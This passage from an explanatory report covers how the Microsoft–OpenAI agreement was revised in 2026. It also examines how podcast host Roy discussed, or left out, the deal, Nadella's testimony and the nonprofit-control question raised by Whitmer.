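Scott's complaint about the bucket of chips looks odd in hindsight, since OpenAI's need for computing power later gave Microsoft much of its influence in the crisis. His worry about Amazon was better founded. The Information (2026) reported that Nadella and Altman negotiated in April 2026 to avoid a legal fight over OpenAI's partnership with Amazon's cloud business. Microsoft and OpenAI then revised their agreement and scrapped its clause on artificial general intelligence. Kantrowitz discussed that change with the technology writer M.G. Siegler, not Roy, according to Big Technology Podcast's episode notes. The companies also changed the share of revenue that OpenAI pays to Microsoft, and The Information's *OpenAI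 to Save $97B in Microsoft Deal* (2026) put the benefit to OpenAI at $97 billion.

Nadella was due to testify on Monday 11 May. On the show on 8 May, one of the hosts predicted that he would "fully throw OpenAI under the bus", but it is unclear from the transcript which host said this. Roy returned on 15 May, and Big Technology Podcast's notes for that episode list Nadella "criticizing his OpenAI partnership" as the first topic and "Did Microsoft play the OpenAI deal right?" as the second. Roy's answer has not been found, so it is not yet known whether he still thought, or had ever thought, that Nadella's manoeuvre was wise.

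Microsoft's investment in OpenAI did well financially. It put in about $13 billion and by October 2025 held a stake worth roughly ten times that. The deal was less successful at keeping OpenAI close. Within about six months of the conversion, Microsoft was giving up revenue and negotiating over OpenAI's work with its largest cloud rival. Nadella seems to have adjusted to this. At a live event with Hard Fork (2026) in June, he described a strategy that relied less on the most advanced models and more on the ecosystem around them, which is close to Roy's prediction in December 2023 that models would become commodities.

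Roy often discussed OpenAI after that, but mostly as a company preparing to go public. One of his June episodes had "Microsoft vs. OpenAI" in its title. He appeared on five Friday shows between 9 October and 6 November 2026, and the notes in Big Technology Podcast (2026) do not list the restructuring or the Microsoft agreement for any of them. The closest topic was a fall in OpenAI's valuation after investors felt "indigestion" at how much they had already invested.

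Roy's only recorded exchange about the charity suggests why he doesn't raise Whitmer's concern. On 8 May, Kantrowitz said that the Musk case was "all about the structure" and that the structure was still unsettled. Roy brought the conversation back to the planned stock market listings. He had said earlier in the show that he now saw everything these companies did "in the lens of everyone racing to IPO as fast as possible". In that light, the conversion did remove an obstacle to a listing. But Whitmer was asking what the public should have received for giving up exclusive nonprofit control, and Roy's known remarks do not address that loss.
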